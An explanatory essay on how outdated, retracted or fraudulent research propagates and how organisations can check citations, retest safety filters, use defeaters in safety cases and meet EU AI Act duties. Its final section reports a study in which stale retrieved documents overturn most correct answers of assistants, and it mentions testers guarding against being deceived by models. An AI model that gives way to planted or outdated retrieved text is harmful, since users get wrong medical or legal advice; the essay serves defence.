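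Tools with access to the web or a database of papers can look up retractions, but many don't do so reliably. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Hammer (2026) tested the free versions of nine tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. Each tool had to give an overview of the topic, list relevant papers, summarise the retracted one, state whether it had been retracted and explain why. ChatGPT 5 did best, with all five answers correct for 8 of the 15 papers. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are designed for research, didn't get all five right for any paper. SciSpace's overviews included the retracted paper without a warning in 8 of 15 cases. Answers also changed when the researchers repeated each question, with Consensus switching between right and wrong answers about a quarter of the time.

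Hammer suspects that the research tools rely on databases that their makers seldom update, but the test couldn't confirm this. Fifteen papers is a small sample, and several of these products now run on newer models, so the scores are a poor guide to any particular tool today. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports similar inconsistency in an experiment by Konradin Metze and colleagues, who gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications that included 50 retracted ones by the same researcher. The chatbots identified the retracted papers unreliably and gave different answers to identical prompts.

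Even a tool that has a record of a retraction can handle the retracted paper badly. Tay compared several research assistants in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*. Some flagged the retraction and explained it, others summarised the paper without a warning, and Scopus AI left the paper out without saying so. Leaving it out protects readers new to the subject, but someone who already relies on the paper won't learn that it was retracted and may assume that the search missed it.

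### The MIT preprint on AI and materials discovery

In late 2024 a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted a preprint, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024), describing a randomised trial of an AI tool among 1,018 scientists at a large American company. The preprint reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and that the best scientists nearly doubled their output while the bottom third gained little.

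The preprint spread quickly. The Wall Street Journal, The Atlantic and Nature's news section covered it, and two eminent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised it. On 27 March 2025, the Congressional Research Service presented it to members of the US Congress as one of three examples in *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work*. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* also lists the European Central Bank, whose president gave a speech on AI on 1 April. People who think about AI risk relied on the preprint too. The Effective Altruism Forum post *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted* notes that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had cited it in arguing that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. The post's author, a physicist who works on computational materials science, had also taken the findings at face value.

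By then MIT already had doubts. Someone with expertise in materials had taken concerns about the paper to Acemoglu, and MIT began a confidential review in early February. On 16 May it announced the result in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), saying it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". In the same statement, Acemoglu and Autor said that nobody should rely on the findings. The congressional briefing and the central bank's speech both came during the three months when MIT was investigating but had not said so publicly, so checking the preprint's status would not have warned their authors.

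Getting a notice onto the preprint itself took a little longer. MIT understood that only authors could ask arXiv to withdraw a paper, and it had told Toner-Rodgers to do so. He hadn't, so MIT asked arXiv directly. On 20 May arXiv's administrators added a second version, marked as withdrawn and without a PDF. That updated arXiv's record, but not the copies that people had already downloaded or loaded into an AI assistant's document store.

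The Wall Street Journal later investigated, and Slashdot's *How An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* quotes the newspaper's conclusion that Toner-Rodgers appears to have invented the whole study. He told other students that the data were real and that he had faked only the agreement to use them. Corning and 3M, which outsiders had suggested as the source of the data, told the Journal that they had not run the experiment or shared data with him.

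A reader with the right background could have seen problems from the start. The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a blog post by someone trained in materials science, lists several:

- Hardly any American company employs more than a thousand people to discover materials, spread across fields as different as metal alloys and biomaterials.
- It would be odd for a company to run such a large trial and then hand the results to a single student.
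- Almost every measure gave a clean, statistically significant result.
- The paper compared the structures of very different materials using a difficult technique, and barely explained how.

Most of the preprint's enthusiastic readers were economists, who were poorly equipped to notice the last of these. The blog's author thinks that peer review at an economics journal might have missed the fraud for the same reason, and that public comments on arXiv would have exposed it sooner. The paper had reached the "revise and resubmit" stage at The Quarterly Journal of Economics, where reviewers had asked for changes but had not rejected it. A rule against relying on unreviewed work would still have protected Congress and the central bank, if only because the journal's review was slow.

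The best response came from the Congressional Research Service, which issued a second version of its briefing within days. The new version removed the case study, noted that an earlier version had included it, and quoted MIT's statement. It also corrected the overall conclusion, whereas many corrections delete a reference but leave in place a conclusion that depended on it. The March version had said that AI helped less experienced workers more in two studies and the most productive workers more in the third. The May version reported only the first pattern.

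### Why machine learning corrects so little

Journals have permanent editors who can retract a paper, but a conference committee largely disperses once the conference is over. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain that the big machine learning conferences have no editorial board that can remove a clearly flawed paper and no standard way to attach a correction. NeurIPS can revoke papers for ethics breaches, but not for honest mistakes. Authors can withdraw an accepted paper, but few do, even after admitting an error.

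Critics therefore publish wherever they can. The Doc2Vec paper, which describes a method for turning documents into lists of numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations, but one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results could not be reproduced. Readers have to piece the problem together from comments scattered around the internet. Another researcher found that a much-discussed training method had looked good only because its authors had set up the rival method badly. He described this on Twitter but never wrote a paper about it, because he thought the field wouldn't value one.

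A published critique may not reach many people. Schaeffer and colleagues mention one, published in the respected online journal Distill, that has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticises. ICLR lets anyone comment publicly on a submission, but few later readers see the comments.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that these are anecdotes, and they were the critics in several of the disputes they describe. Nobody seems to have counted the accepted machine learning papers that have serious known errors and no notice of them. But the rules do have this gap, so a search for retractions will find almost nothing about this literature, however many of its papers are wrong.

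Forum posts and system cards are even harder to track, because they can change without notice. If the author corrects a number, a person who quoted the old one may appear to have made it up unless they saved a copy of the original.

### A conference track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues want NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR to set up a "Refutations and Critiques" track, where researchers could publish peer-reviewed criticism of earlier conference papers, including their own. They chose the name because a result can be reproducible and still misleading. For example, several papers warned that AI models will deteriorate as they train on text written by earlier models. The experiments are reproducible, but in them each new model trained only on the previous model's output. When researchers mixed in real data, as developers would, the models deteriorated little or not at all.

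Reviewers would judge whether a critique was rigorous and constructive, whether it addressed the paper's central claims, and how influential the paper had been. The original authors could reply. Reviewing could not always be anonymous, because the evidence might include public exchanges between the two sides. The conference would also link each accepted critique to the paper it criticised. For people who rely on research, this link would be the most valuable part, because they usually find the original paper first and have no reason to look for a rebuttal.

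To show what a submission might look like, the team released a separate paper about a study that ICLR 2025 had chosen for an oral presentation, one of its highest distinctions. They re-examined the study's evidence, ran more experiments with its code, and concluded that the evidence did not support its central claim. This took far more work than a conference reviewer could do in a few weeks. The team asks readers to treat the paper as a sample of the format, but they also stand behind the analysis.

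Critics might use the proposed track for trivial complaints or to attack rivals, so the criteria exclude minor errors and personal remarks. Some people also think the track is unnecessary because the main conferences already accept important critiques and have even given prizes to some. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that critiques are harder to get through review because reviewers are often indifferent to the work being criticized and are occasionally connected with it.

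A critique can also be wrong. One team announced that it had broken a defence for image classifiers, then found errors in its own experiments and had to revise the claim. An official track would give such a mistake more authority than a blog post would. The proposed remedy is several rounds of exchange between the two sides. This would probably catch many errors but take more time from reviewers, who are already scarce.

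NeurIPS published the proposal in its 2025 position paper track, but that did not commit the conference to acting on it, and it is unclear whether any conference has adopted the idea. Among smaller outlets, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* invites reproducibility studies and gives them a special certification, the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge holds its own conference, and the Alignment Journal plans to consider refutations. None of them puts a notice on the original paper, so for now readers have to search for corrections themselves.

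### Checking a citation

Few organisations can keep every reference current, but it is worth doing for any claim that would change a decision if it turned out to be false or out of date.

1. Cite the exact version, including a preprint's version number. Save a copy of the file, and do the same for forum posts, system cards and web pages, with the date. The two versions of the congressional briefing have the same title and report number but reach different conclusions.

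2. Look for a published version and compare the conclusions. Search by author as well as title, because titles change: *Emergent Misalignment* appeared in Nature under a different name. Read the two abstracts side by side, then the main result and the limits on it. Sometimes nothing has changed. The abstract of Schaeffer and colleagues' proposal is the same in the preprint and at NeurIPS. If the published claim is narrower, as with *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, use the narrower one.

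3. Check for a retraction or withdrawal. Look at the newest version on arXiv or the publisher's page, then search the Retraction Watch Database. The database had more than 59,000 entries by May 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2025), and is now part of Crossref, which registers the permanent identifiers (DOIs) of most journal articles. NISO, an American standards body for libraries and publishers, issued a recommended practice for retractions in 2024. Under it, publishers put "RETRACTED:" at the start of the title, publish a separate notice that anyone can read, and pass the information on to databases. The practice is voluntary, so a missing label isn't proof that a paper is in good standing.

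4. Search for later work. Google Scholar and similar services list the papers that cite a given one. Start with the most recent, and look for words such as "replication", "revisiting" and "baseline", and for the names of newer models. Then check the authors' own websites and forum accounts, where they may have posted changes of mind that no database records. Alexander Turner's regrets about the power-seeking theorems are in comments on LessWrong. When a later paper describes a result, open the source before repeating the description, since at least one review has read METR's speedup as a slowdown.

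5. Set a review trigger. Choose an event that would affect this particular claim, and add a date in case nobody notices the event. If a living review covers the subject, each update is a convenient time to check.

6. Record what was checked and when. Include searches that found nothing, because "no retraction found in May" and "nobody looked" call for different responses in December. Name a person who will do the next check.

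The third and fourth steps are worth repeating shortly before publishing a document or approving a system, because a reference list that was clean when drafted may not be clean six months later. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2023) put the number of retractions in the database at 40,000, so the database grew by about 19,000 in the two years to May 2025, or 26 a day, though some of the new entries concern old retractions.

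### What software can do

Software can do much of the searching. By 2023 the reference managers EndNote, Papers and Zotero were using the Retraction Watch Database to alert users to retracted papers. A small program could check a company's whole reference list every night. Judging whether a claim still holds is much harder to automate.

| Task | What software does well | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
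| Exact version | Saves the file, version number and date | Can't recover an edited post that nobody saved |
| Published version | Matches authors and similar titles | Misses some papers whose titles have changed, and may overlook a narrower conclusion |
| Retractions | Compares DOIs with a database and sends alerts | Finds nothing for most forum posts and system cards, or for errors that nobody has formally acknowledged |
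| Later work | Sends an alert when a new paper cites the old one, and sorts the results | Misses critiques on social media, and can misread a result |
| Review trigger | Watches the calendar and developers' release notes | Misses changes that a company doesn't announce |
| Record | Logs each search automatically | Can't decide whether the evidence is still good enough |

A language model can help with the second and fourth rows if it has the documents in front of it. It helps to ask the model to quote the sentence in each version that states the main conclusion, which a person can then verify in a minute. Asking a model to judge from memory whether a paper still stands failed in Thelwall's test.

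### A sample record

Suppose a company is deciding whether to buy AI coding tools, and an employee wants to cite METR's trial in a memo. The company and its review dates are invented, but the research details are real.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim in the memo | "In a trial in early 2025, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI." |
| Source | Becker and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* |
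| Version | METR's preprint of July 2025, version 1; PDF saved with this record |
| What was tested | 16 programmers working on their own projects, mostly with Cursor Pro and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet |
| Uncertainty | Confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer |
| Peer-reviewed version | None identified |
| Retraction or withdrawal | None identified; METR still features the trial on its home page |
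| Later work by the authors | METR's follow-up, February 2026: probably a speedup with newer tools, but the data are too weak for a reliable figure |
| Later work by others | Lijo, 2026: reproduced the 19% from the public data, but a method better suited to a small sample gave an interval that just includes zero |
| Standing | Sound as a record of early 2025; probably out of date for current tools |
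| Acceptable use | As evidence that a company should measure the effect of AI tools itself, because programmers misjudged their own speed |
| Unacceptable use | As an estimate of how today's tools would affect the company's programmers |
| Review trigger | A new randomised trial, a reviewed version or a correction; otherwise 5 March 2027 |
| Last checked | 5 December 2026, by the head of engineering |

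Most reference lists lack the two rows on use. Without them, a colleague who finds the memo next year will see a correct figure with a correct source, and may well put it on a slide about whatever coding tool the company is using by then.

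## What to do when a finding behind a deployed system changes

A company that keeps a record for each important citation should notice when a finding is no longer considered reliable. It then has to work out which of its decisions depended on the finding and which to change first.

A hypothetical pharmacy chain runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions about medicines. A filter checks each answer and blocks it if it looks dangerous, for example if it gives a dose too high for a child. The chain chose this filter because a preprint reported that, with the filter running, only 0.6% of risky questions led to a dangerous answer reaching the user. The researchers had tested the filter on the model the chatbot then used. The chain's supplier has since replaced that model, and nobody has published a test of the filter on the new one.

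### Tracing what depends on the finding

Searching the chain's documents for the preprint's title will find the decisions that cite it. Other decisions are harder to find, because people copy numbers without their sources. An engineer may have taken the filter's settings from the preprint's appendix, and a manager may have repeated the 0.6% in a plan that someone else then used. The chain can look for these decisions by searching for the number, asking the people who made the decisions, and checking what later relied on each document. Some dependencies are outside the company, for example in a test procedure it bought or an official framework that cites the preprint.

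For each decision, the company should ask what it would have done without the preprint. If it would have decided differently, the decision depends directly on the preprint. If other evidence would have been enough, the dependence is weak, and the decision may need only a new reference. The table lists the company's decisions in the order it should review them.

| Decision | Dependence on the preprint | Harm if the preprint no longer applies |
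|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists stopped checking answers about doses. | Direct: the approval quotes the 0.6%. | Severe: customers could take dangerous doses. |
| Staff review only one conversation in 1,000. | Direct: the chain assumed that failures were rare. | Severe: failures could continue unnoticed. |
| The filter blocks answers that score above 0.8 for danger. | Direct: the value comes from the appendix. | Serious: the setting may be wrong for the new model. |
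| The chain bought this filter instead of a rival's. | Weak: the chain's own trial also favoured it. | Serious, if the rival's filter works better. |
| A leaflet says that fewer than 1 in 100 risky questions get a dangerous answer. | Direct | Moderate: customers may trust the chatbot too much. |
| A training slide mentions the preprint. | Hardly any | Slight |

The choice of filter ranks above the leaflet even though it depends less on the preprint, because a worse filter could injure people.

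The chain used the same preprint to justify removing a check and having staff review very few conversations. The review rate is easy to overlook because it isn't part of the filter. Suppose customers ask 10,000 risky questions a month and the failure rate has risen to 5%. The chatbot then gives 500 dangerous answers a month, but staff who read one conversation in 1,000 will see one of them every two months on average.

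### Four responses

The chain can narrow its claim, retest, or replace the safeguard, test or threshold that it adopted because of the finding. It can also suspend the use.

| Response | When it fits | What the chain might do |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the claim | The finding still holds, but under fewer conditions. | Rely on the filter for adults' doses only, if later work finds that it misses errors in children's doses |
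| Retest | Nobody knows whether the finding holds for the current system, and a test is practical. | Try the filter on the new model's answers |
| Replace the measure | Good evidence shows that the measure doesn't work well enough, and a better one is available. | Install a filter that has passed tests on the new model |
| Suspend the use | Serious harm could occur before the company can finish any of the other responses. | Stop the chatbot from answering questions about doses |

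How a company should respond depends on what happened to the finding. It should usually retest a result that newer models may have made outdated, and replace the measure based on it if later work has refuted the result. After a failed replication, retesting on the company's own system is more useful than arguing about which team was right. If the authors have withdrawn the paper, the company should first find out why.

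Narrowing the safety claim takes the least work of any response and is the easiest to do badly. If the chain edits its safety documents to say that the filter works for adults' doses, but the chatbot still answers questions about children, customers are no safer.

A company can suspend only part of a product. The chain could have pharmacists check every answer about doses while it retests the filter, and let the chatbot keep answering questions about opening hours. A partial suspension disrupts less, so the company can justify it on weaker evidence.

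However it responds to the changed finding, the company should keep the old record and mark it as superseded, with the date and a link to its replacement. If a customer was harmed before the change, investigators will need to know what the company believed then and why. The correction may also turn out to be wrong, and the company could then restore the earlier decision without having to reconstruct it.

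### Two comparisons from late 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables, *n*. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that together they satisfy a list of simple conditions. OpenAI's algorithm takes time that grows roughly as exp(*n*/√log *n*) (Aaronson, 2026), which is slower than exponential growth.

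Many papers had proved that if the hypothesis was true, some other problem had no fast solution. Their proofs are still correct, but because the hypothesis is false, they no longer show that those other problems are hard. The problems may still be hard. Anthropic estimated that more than 800 papers had assumed the hypothesis, according to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, a Polish news report. Daniel Lokshtanov, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that about 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need another look (NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*). Theorists normally state such an assumption by name, which makes the affected papers fairly easy to find. The pharmacy chain's documents would be easier to trace if they said "assuming that the filter works as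 well on our model as on the one in the preprint".

In the second case, the companies involved decided to replace the affected methods. In December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's post-quantum standards, designed to withstand future quantum computers, use different mathematics and are unaffected. Both companies had planned to finish moving to those standards several years from now, but they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. They could replace the old methods because tested alternatives already existed. They saw no immediate threat that would justify switching anything off. The companies are withholding the details, so other organisations have to decide whether to act on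 a warning they can't check.

### How many clean cases a retest needs

The pharmacy chain decides to retest. It takes a random sample of risky questions that customers recently asked, puts them to the new model with the filter running, and has pharmacists judge every answer that gets through the filter. Each dangerous answer they find counts as a failure.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability that *n* cases in a row are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

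(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 59 clean cases, the bound is 4.95%, which supports the claim "below 5%". With 299, it is just under 1%. The right-hand column of the table gives the chance of a clean test if the filter's failure rate is still the 0.6% reported in the preprint.

| Cases, all clean | Claim they support | Chance of a clean test if the true rate is 0.6% |
|---|---|---|
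| 59 | Below 5% | 70% |
| 149 | Below 2% | 41% |
| 299 | Below 1% | 17% |
| 498 | Below 0.6% | 5% |
| 2,995 | Below 0.1% | Practically zero |

A strict test will therefore often fail a filter that works as well as it did before. The chain can instead plan a larger test that permits one failure, which needs 93 cases to support "below 5%" and 473 to support "below 1%". It has to choose this rule before testing begins. If it ran 59 cases, saw one failure and only then added 34 more, a filter with a true failure rate of 5% would pass either the original or the extended test about 7.5% of the time, instead of at most 5%.

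The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The test questions are a random sample of the questions that the claim is about. A sentinel bridge, which deliberately uses the hardest cases, can reveal a problem but can't supply this bound.
- The cases are independent. Thirty questions in ten wordings each do not count as 300 cases.
- The model, the filter and their settings stay the same during the test and afterwards.
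- The pharmacists recognise every failure. If they notice only 80% of them, 299 clean cases support a bound of about 1.25%, not 1%.
- The chain fixes the number of cases in advance and counts every result.

Random sampling suits a chatbot whose users mostly want correct answers. It is much less informative about attackers, who look for the rare request that works and then use it repeatedly. A company that worries about deliberate misuse also needs testers who try to break the safeguard.

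Suppose the chain runs 299 cases and finds three failures. The estimated failure rate is 1%, but the 95% upper bound is about 2.6%. The chain can still say the rate is "below 5%", but not "below 1%". At 10,000 risky questions a month, a rate of 2.6% would mean 260 dangerous answers. The chain therefore keeps pharmacists checking answers about doses, has staff review far more conversations, removes the sentence from the leaflet and starts looking for a better filter.

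### Defeaters in safety cases

A safety case makes this kind of reasoning explicit. It breaks a broad claim, such as "the chatbot is safe enough to answer questions about doses", into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. A defeater is a recorded reason to doubt one of the steps. For the pharmacy chain, one defeater is that the researchers tested the filter on a different model. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) give the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, with the defeater "unless unexpected wind shear or turbulence occurs at higher altitudes".

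*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, proposes that people who write a safety case should search systematically for defeaters and list in the finished document the ones they have answered. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to AI. Investigators can refute a defeater or confirm it, and if they confirm it, the company has to change the system or the argument. The company can also accept a remaining doubt after assessing the risk. Until the defeater is resolved in one of these ways, the claim it challenges counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it. A single outdated preprint can therefore leave the claim "the chatbot is safe enough" unsupported, even though nobody has shown that the chatbot is unsafe.

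Applied literally, this rule would leave many AI safety cases permanently unsupported, because researchers keep publishing new reasons for doubt. Barrett and colleagues therefore suggest an order for dealing with defeaters. Doubts about the logic of the argument come first, followed by those that might require the biggest changes. Each of the rest gets a score, in which the company can give the three parts different weights:

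priority = (probability that the doubt is right + gain in confidence if it is refuted) ÷ effort to investigate

They tried the score on a claim that a company could detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its system offline within seven days. This allowed one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to switch the system off. One doubt was that earlier attacks, made without AI, had gone unnoticed for weeks. Another was that managers under pressure to keep the system online might not follow the shutdown procedure. With invented inputs, the scores were:

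- Slow detection: (0.75 + 0.08) ÷ 0.6 = 1.38
- Ignored shutdown procedure: (0.65 + 0.03) ÷ 0.8 = 0.85

The company would look into slow detection first. However, the result depends almost entirely on the probabilities, because they are so much larger than the gains in confidence. Barrett and colleagues advise checking how much the result depends on the weights. Multiplying the two numbers instead of adding them would give the same order here but make the gain in confidence matter more. The score also leaves out how much harm a failure would cause, so a company would need to consider that separately.

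Putting a number on confidence in the whole argument is harder still. Barrett and colleagues found that a seven-part fragment reaches 95% confidence only if each part is about 99.3% certain (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95), assuming that the parts are independent and the claim needs all of them. Under these assumptions, adding another uncertain step always lowers overall confidence, so a more thorough safety case can look worse than a careless one. Such figures are more useful for comparing doubts than for deciding whether a system is safe.

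Gohar and colleagues address a more ordinary problem, which is that companies document defeaters poorly or not at all. From 46 papers they derived 16 things to record, and they arranged these on a one-page card. A shortened card for the pharmacy chain might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Doubt | The preprint's 0.6% failure rate may not apply to the new model. |
| What prompted it | The supplier replaced the model. |
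| Raised by | The chain's safety engineer |
| Where it applies | Risky questions about medicines; the filter |
| Severity | High: a wrong dose could cause serious injury. |
| Evidence | 3 failures in 299 random cases; upper bound 2.6% |
| Response | Claim narrowed to "below 5%"; pharmacists check answers about doses. |
| Remaining risk | Deliberate misuse, which the test did not cover |
| Objections and replies | The supplier said that the new model was safer, but had no test of it with this filter. |
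| Recheck | A new model, a change to the filter, or a serious complaint |
| Status | Confirmed; search for a better filter under way |

The card can also record doubts that the company has considered and dismissed. Gohar and colleagues argue that rejected arguments can be as informative as accepted ones. If someone raises the same doubt two years later, after the people who dismissed it have left, their successors can check whether the old reasons still apply. The cards look practical, but Gohar and colleagues have tried them on only two cases and have not yet studied how well other people use them.

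### Safety cases that update as evidence arrives

A safety case for a bridge can stay much the same for years, because the bridge does. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, propose safety cases that change along with the AI system. Their design has three parts:

- A builder imports the results of risk assessments, tests and monitoring. It updates the case after each round of testing and keeps the links between each risk, its safeguard and the evidence.
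- A validator lets a government body or an accredited outsider check that the case is complete, that the evidence is authentic and that the safeguards still work.
- A registry stores the approved versions, so that auditors can compare systems and trace changes.

For the pharmacy chain, the builder could mark the claim "below 5%" as unsupported as soon as monitoring suggested a higher failure rate. The chain would need to set the 5% threshold in advance and have a person approve any change to it. Otherwise, someone could rewrite the claim to fit bad results, and the case would always appear sound.

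Automation works less well when the supplier changes a model without notice, because, as Lee and colleagues point out, the company then can't freeze the system it approved. The company can partly remedy this by sending the model the same few dozen questions every night and looking for a sudden change in its answers. A change would prompt a proper retest, though it wouldn't show whether the new version was safe.

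Software is also poor at processing evidence that comes as an argument instead of a number. Gohar and colleagues note that existing systems for continuous updating respond only to triggers someone has specified, and don't handle changes in context. A forum post explaining why a whole class of filters fails would affect the pharmacy chain's safety case, but someone would have to read the post and recognise its relevance.

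### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this good practice a legal duty for companies that provide the most capable models. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the potential for large-scale harm, to evaluate them using protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing. Article 53 requires providers to keep a model's technical documentation, including its evaluation results, up to date.

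A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply. The European Commission (2025) published its safety and security chapter in July. In it, companies that sign accept that they will often need to use at least state-of-the-art methods. They may use a less advanced method only if it can conclusively rule out systemic risk. They also recognise that evaluation continues throughout a model's life and that they must keep assessing whether their safeguards work. The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

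The standard also covers elicitation, the methods that testers use to bring out everything a model can do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) requires testers to try to avoid underestimating the model or being deceived by it, and to match the resources of likely attackers, for example by giving the model tools, more computing time or extra training. A test that met this standard last year may not meet it now, even if the model hasn't changed, because attackers and testers have found better methods.

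Before releasing a model, signatories to the Code send the Commission's AI Office a model report explaining why they consider the model's risks acceptable. Under Measure 7.6, they must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification. The Code's examples include a material change in the model's abilities or use, a serious incident, and research that casts doubt on the earlier evaluations or greatly improves the available methods. A new finding can therefore oblige a company to revise its report even if the company has not changed the model.

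If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Signatories also send an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed. Each update includes a version number, a date and a log of what changed and why. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is written from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer and draws mainly on the Code. It includes a section on updating model reports.

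These duties fall on the model's provider. The chapter does not apply to the pharmacy chain, which only builds a chatbot on the model, and it does not guarantee that the chain will see the full report. The chain could still use the Code's list of events to decide when to review its chatbot, and ask for a contract term that requires its supplier to notify it of model changes.

### Assistants that answer from stored papers

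Outdated findings can also reach users through an assistant that answers from stored papers. This method, retrieval-augmented generation, is meant to make answers more current. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) examines what happens when the stored document is out of date.

They collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. They first asked a model each question without any document. If it answered correctly, they asked again with an outdated document and counted how often it changed to a wrong answer:

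poisoning rate = correct answers that became wrong ÷ answers that were correct without the document

In one experiment, an outdated document overturned 30% of the correct answers from Meta's Llama 3.1 and 37% of those from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, even though the prompt did not tell the models to follow it. When the prompt did tell them to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is a stronger and more knowledgeable model, but a single outdated document still overturned 74 of its 83 correct answers to medical questions.

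Operators often tell an assistant to rely on its documents so that it won't invent things. Ahmed and colleagues show that the same instruction makes an old document more harmful. Removing the instruction might bring back invented answers, so it is safer to improve the information in the documents.

Models can keep following outdated advice even when the prompt gives the current date. For 50 of the cases, Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same old document and changed only the date of the question, so that the advice was either still valid or out of date. The models adjusted their answers only slightly. When the prompt also stated when the advice had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the correct answer in all 50 cases. The largest Llama model did so in 47 cases when this was stated in a sentence and in all 50 when it was stated in a small table. Smaller models improved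 less.

Each paper in a store should therefore carry its publication date, the date of its tests, the model snapshot, its review status and links to any correction or successor. It should also have a plain statement of where it no longer applies, inside the text that the assistant retrieves. For the pharmacy chain's preprint, that might read:

*This result applies to the chatbot's previous model only. It does not apply to the model in use since June 2026. For that model, use the chain's retest of November 2026.*

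The note has to name the models as well as the date, because a finding about an old model still holds for people who run it. A change in the law usually applies to everyone from a certain day, so AI safety papers are harder to label in this respect than the documents in the experiment.

Changing how the search step ranks documents can also help. Ahmed and colleagues tested a method that ranked documents by age as well as relevance, using sets of one current and two outdated documents. It cut the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. It helped little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push outdated documents to the top. Even correct dates can mislead in AI research, because new papers often describe old models.

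Before trusting an assistant, an operator can run a small version of this experiment, using perhaps 50 questions on which the evidence has changed and the old and new papers for each. The operator asks each question with no documents, with the old paper, with the new one and with both, then adds the note and repeats the trials that include the old paper. For some questions, the newer paper should be worse than the old one, such as a tiny study of a weaker model, because an assistant that always prefers the latest paper would get those wrong. The operator's own results will be a better guide than Ahmed and colleagues' results, because their benchmark included no AI safety papers and OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.5. The operator should repeat the test whenever the model behind the assistant changes.
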